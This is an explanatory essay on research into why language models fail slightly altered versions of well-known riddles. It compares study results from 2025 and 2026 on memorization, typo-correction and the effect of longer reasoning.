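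In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but did not accept that AI had mastered such prompts. The bet's five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

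Marcus's new prompt was harder than the ones in the bet, though, so the failures don't show that OpenAI had patched the old ones. He also reports that GPT-4o got a simpler prompt right, which asked for a nightclub scene in which a scientist has a red basketball balanced on a blue frisbee. That prompt is much closer to the ones in the bet. He called the model "markedly better" than the one from 2022. Together with Alexander's results, this makes real progress a more likely explanation than a patch for five prompts, even if Marcus is right that the model hadn't mastered the skill.

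A fair test of the riddles would pair each famous altered puzzle with several unpublished ones of about the same difficulty, and run them all many times on an older and a newer model. If OpenAI only patched the transparent-doors puzzle, the newer model should do better on that puzzle and about as badly as before on the unpublished ones. If the newer model reads questions more accurately, it should improve on both. The test should also include the original puzzles, because a model that has learned to treat familiar riddles as altered might wrongly advise contestants not to switch when the doors are closed.

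## Do controlled tests find the same failure, and do newer models still make it?

Three groups of researchers tested altered puzzles systematically in 2025, and all three found the failure that Fraser had been posting about. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind collected 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial by changing as little of the text as they could. They gave each version to ten models once, and people marked the answers. GPT-4o got 75% of the original puzzles right but only 20% of the trivial ones.

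### Chameleons, ducks and a 300 kg boat

One of the original puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. Can they all end up the same color?

Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons were one color, the other two counts would both be zero, so their difference would be zero. That can happen only if two of the counts differ by a multiple of 3 at the start. Here the differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can't all become one color.

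The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the answer is now yes, and the reason is simple. If each purple chameleon meets a yellow one, all 47 end up maroon.

Gemini 1.5 Pro answered no. It worked through remainders after division by 3, as the original puzzle requires, but used a remainder of 1 for 47 when the correct remainder is 2. With the correct remainder, its method would have given no reason to answer no. OpenAI's o1 answered yes, but its reasoning was also longer than necessary. It showed that the usual objection doesn't rule out an all-maroon island, but never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could just pair off.

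o1 gave a more clearly memorized answer to a riddle about ducks. In the original, one duck has two others ahead of it, another has two behind it, and one is in the middle, so three ducks in a line are enough. The altered version puts two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, which makes five ducks. o1 answered three and explained that "the chicken" was a duck nicknamed "Chicken".

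Models can also imitate the original puzzle's solution without reproducing it correctly. In one altered river-crossing puzzle, four people and their supplies weigh 290 kg, and the boat can carry 300 kg, up from 100 kg in the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights correctly and noted that the total was within the limit. It then said that they couldn't all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg", and proposed five crossings. This plan wouldn't solve the original puzzle, because one trip carries 170 kg, which is over the 100 kg limit.

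### How far the scores fell

Yan, Xu and colleagues at ByteDance ran a similar test in Chinese for *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), using 158 pairs of written problems, mostly at elementary school level. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. Each model had five tries at every problem, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

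Six models appear in both studies. These are their scores from 2025, as percentages of answers that were right:

| Model | Malek and colleagues: original | Malek and colleagues: altered | Yan and colleagues: original | Yan and colleagues: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 72.9 | 21.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 69.8 | 22.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 77.3 | 26.8 |
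| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 73.7 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 86.5 | 22.7 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 86.1 | 29.9 |

Each model scored within six points of the same mark on the original problems in both studies, but four of the six models did much worse on Yan and colleagues' altered problems than on the other study's. Thirty-two of Yan and colleagues' altered problems are harder than they look because they have no solution and the model has to say so, which DeepSeek-R1 did on only 3% of its tries. But these problems explain little of the difference, since leaving them out would raise o1's score from 30% to only about 34%.

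How the researchers chose their puzzles makes the gaps look larger. Malek and colleagues told the puzzle writers to pick originals that models could already solve and to keep an alteration only if it fooled a large model, so a gap was almost guaranteed, at least for the models they checked. Yan and colleagues also picked originals that leading models handled well, but their rules don't require a model to fail the altered versions, so their result is better evidence that the failure was common in early 2025.

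### Memory or ordinary mistakes?

Models could fail altered puzzles for reasons other than repeating memorized answers, so Malek and colleagues read the solutions and marked any that contained assumptions or steps from the original puzzle that didn't belong. These leftovers were strongly linked to wrong answers for o1, appearing in 32 of its 39 wrong answers and only 6 of its 58 right ones. The link was weaker for GPT-4o, which had leftovers in 63 of its 78 wrong answers but also in 13 of its 19 right ones.

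They also reworded 64 of the altered puzzles to look less like the originals. The chameleons became fans of three soccer teams who switch to the third team when they meet. All nine models they tested did better on the reworded puzzles. GPT-4o went from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and o3, a newer OpenAI reasoning model, from 75% to 80%.

The higher scores suggest that the familiar wording was to blame, but they probably overstate its effect. The researchers had kept the altered puzzles that fooled a model, and they kept a rewording only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. Scores would probably have risen somewhat even if the wording made no difference, as they do when somebody retests a model only on the questions it got wrong. o1 also got 41% of the reworded puzzles wrong. Some of those wrong answers may still be memorized, since anyone who knows the chameleon puzzle could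 recognize it in the version about soccer fans.

Yan and colleagues tested whether models mistake the changes for typos. They told each model that the problems contained no mistakes and that it should follow the literal wording. With this instruction, o1's score on the altered problems rose from 30% to 41%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 23% to 26%. Correcting supposed typos may therefore account for some of the wrong answers, but both models remained far below the 86% they had scored on the original problems.

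### When more reasoning made things worse

Reasoning models did best in Malek and colleagues' test. Between the original and altered puzzles, o3's score fell by 13 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 56. But o3 was also newer and better in other ways, so its smaller drop doesn't show that the written reasoning helped.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, made a cleaner comparison by testing some models with reasoning switched on and off. They wrote 80 altered puzzles based on ten classics and gave each model 16 tries at every puzzle. In May 2025, switching reasoning on cut Qwen3-32B's score from 68% to 37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 73% to 53%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 66%. Because all 80 puzzles came from only ten classics, one or two of those classics could move these scores a lot.

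Qwen3-32B usually identified the changes but still gave mostly wrong answers. Jang and colleagues had another language model check whether the opening paragraphs of Qwen3-32B's reasoning reflected the altered condition. They did in 96% of attempts, but only 38% of those attempts ended in the right answer.

In an altered version of Fibonacci's breeding-rabbits puzzle, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never grows. The model's reasoning treated this as "temporarily infertile" and went back to the usual growing series. Another prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving disks between pegs), and the reasoning treated that statement as a typo. The typo explanation is therefore right for some answers.

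Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems, and counted the share that was closer to the original solution. When the final answer was wrong, that share tended to grow as the reasoning went on. Fraser had seen DeepSeek's model go from right answers to wrong ones in much the same way.

A tight limit on reasoning length raised Qwen3-32B's score on altered competition math problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 73% to 29%. The model needed long reasoning to solve the hard original problems, but that reasoning also led to errors on the altered ones.

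### The picture in late 2026

*Misguided Attention*, by the GitHub user cpldcpu, is a public collection of prompts described as "slight variations of commonly known thought experiments, riddles or paradoxes". cpldcpu started it in May 2024, a month before Fraser's sheep post. Anyone can use it to test a newer model, but companies could have trained on the public prompts, so a high score today would be hard to interpret.

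New questions avoid this problem. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, wrote 100 of them, most of which aren't altered riddles but do invite a familiar wrong answer. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. In March 2026 the best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, gave right answers 80% of the time and got 74% of the questions right on every try. (Tang reports ten tries per question, but also 300 responses per model to 100 questions, which makes three.)

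The strongest models have improved a great deal since then. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests models on new questions modeled on popular social media posts that showed chatbots making elementary mistakes. The set has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group differ only in details such as names or layout. In November 2026 the researchers reported results for 18 models, with six tries at each question. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of individual tries.

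Those five averaged only 86% on a much stricter measure, the chance of getting all four questions in a group right four times each. A model tries each question six times, and its chance for that question is the share of possible sets of four tries that are all correct. The group's score is the product of the four chances. A model with 23 right answers out of 24 in a group scores 1/3, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries at the question it once got wrong avoid the wrong answer.

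#### Does this bear out Fraser's complaint?

Fraser's complaint that answers change from one try to the next now barely applies to the best model. When asked the same question four times, GPT-6.2 Astra gives a mixture of right and wrong answers only about 0.4% of the time. The figure is 6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 31% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, so the complaint still applies to some models people use.

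But Fraser also objected that users can't tell in advance when the answer will be wrong, and that remains a problem even with the best models. When one of the top 12 models had trouble with a group of four very similar questions, it was usually with only one of them. Someone who has seen a model answer three correctly therefore can't safely assume that it will get the fourth right. Wrong answers are also harder to catch when the model gives the same one every time, because asking again doesn't reveal the mistake.

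Most of these mistakes, about 73%, came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points, and had little to do with memorized answers. In about 8%, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. In one example from Kelly and colleagues, the model gave a textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key constraint they had altered.

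The failure that made Fraser known still happens, but in less than 1% of all tries in the test. The figure is approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, did the labeling. Kelly and colleagues also don't say how many of their questions are altered puzzles, so the figure can't be compared with the failure rates from 2025.

The test makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, partly because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had tripped up at least one slightly older model. The questions are also harder for people than they sound. Four people who tried one question from each group with pen and paper got 91% right, even though the researchers had already dropped questions that fewer than three of the four could solve. People fell for false premises too. On one candidate question, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event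 that never happened, much like saying that Moses took two of each animal.

GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 87% of single tries and its successor GPT-6.2 Sol on 97%. OpenAI can't have patched these questions one by one, because they were new and Kelly and colleagues hadn't used either model to find them. It may have trained the newer model on questions of the same general kinds, but a model that learns from old examples to handle new questions has improved more broadly than one patched to answer particular questions.

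More reasoning now also seems to help. On the 18 groups that test reasoning and language, 15 of the 18 models did better on the strict measure at their highest reasoning setting than at a low one. GPT-6.2 Sol went from 60% to 84%. Jang and colleagues found the reverse with Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, although the 18 groups cover much more than altered puzzles.

### A proof that no model could have memorized

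The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had a proof to memorize until November 2026, when AI helped produce one. Kelly and colleagues cite a version by Alpöge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a text that only resembled a proof would fail. The proof shows that AI can do more than repeat answers it has already seen, but Kelly and colleagues were still finding memorized answers to riddles in the same month.
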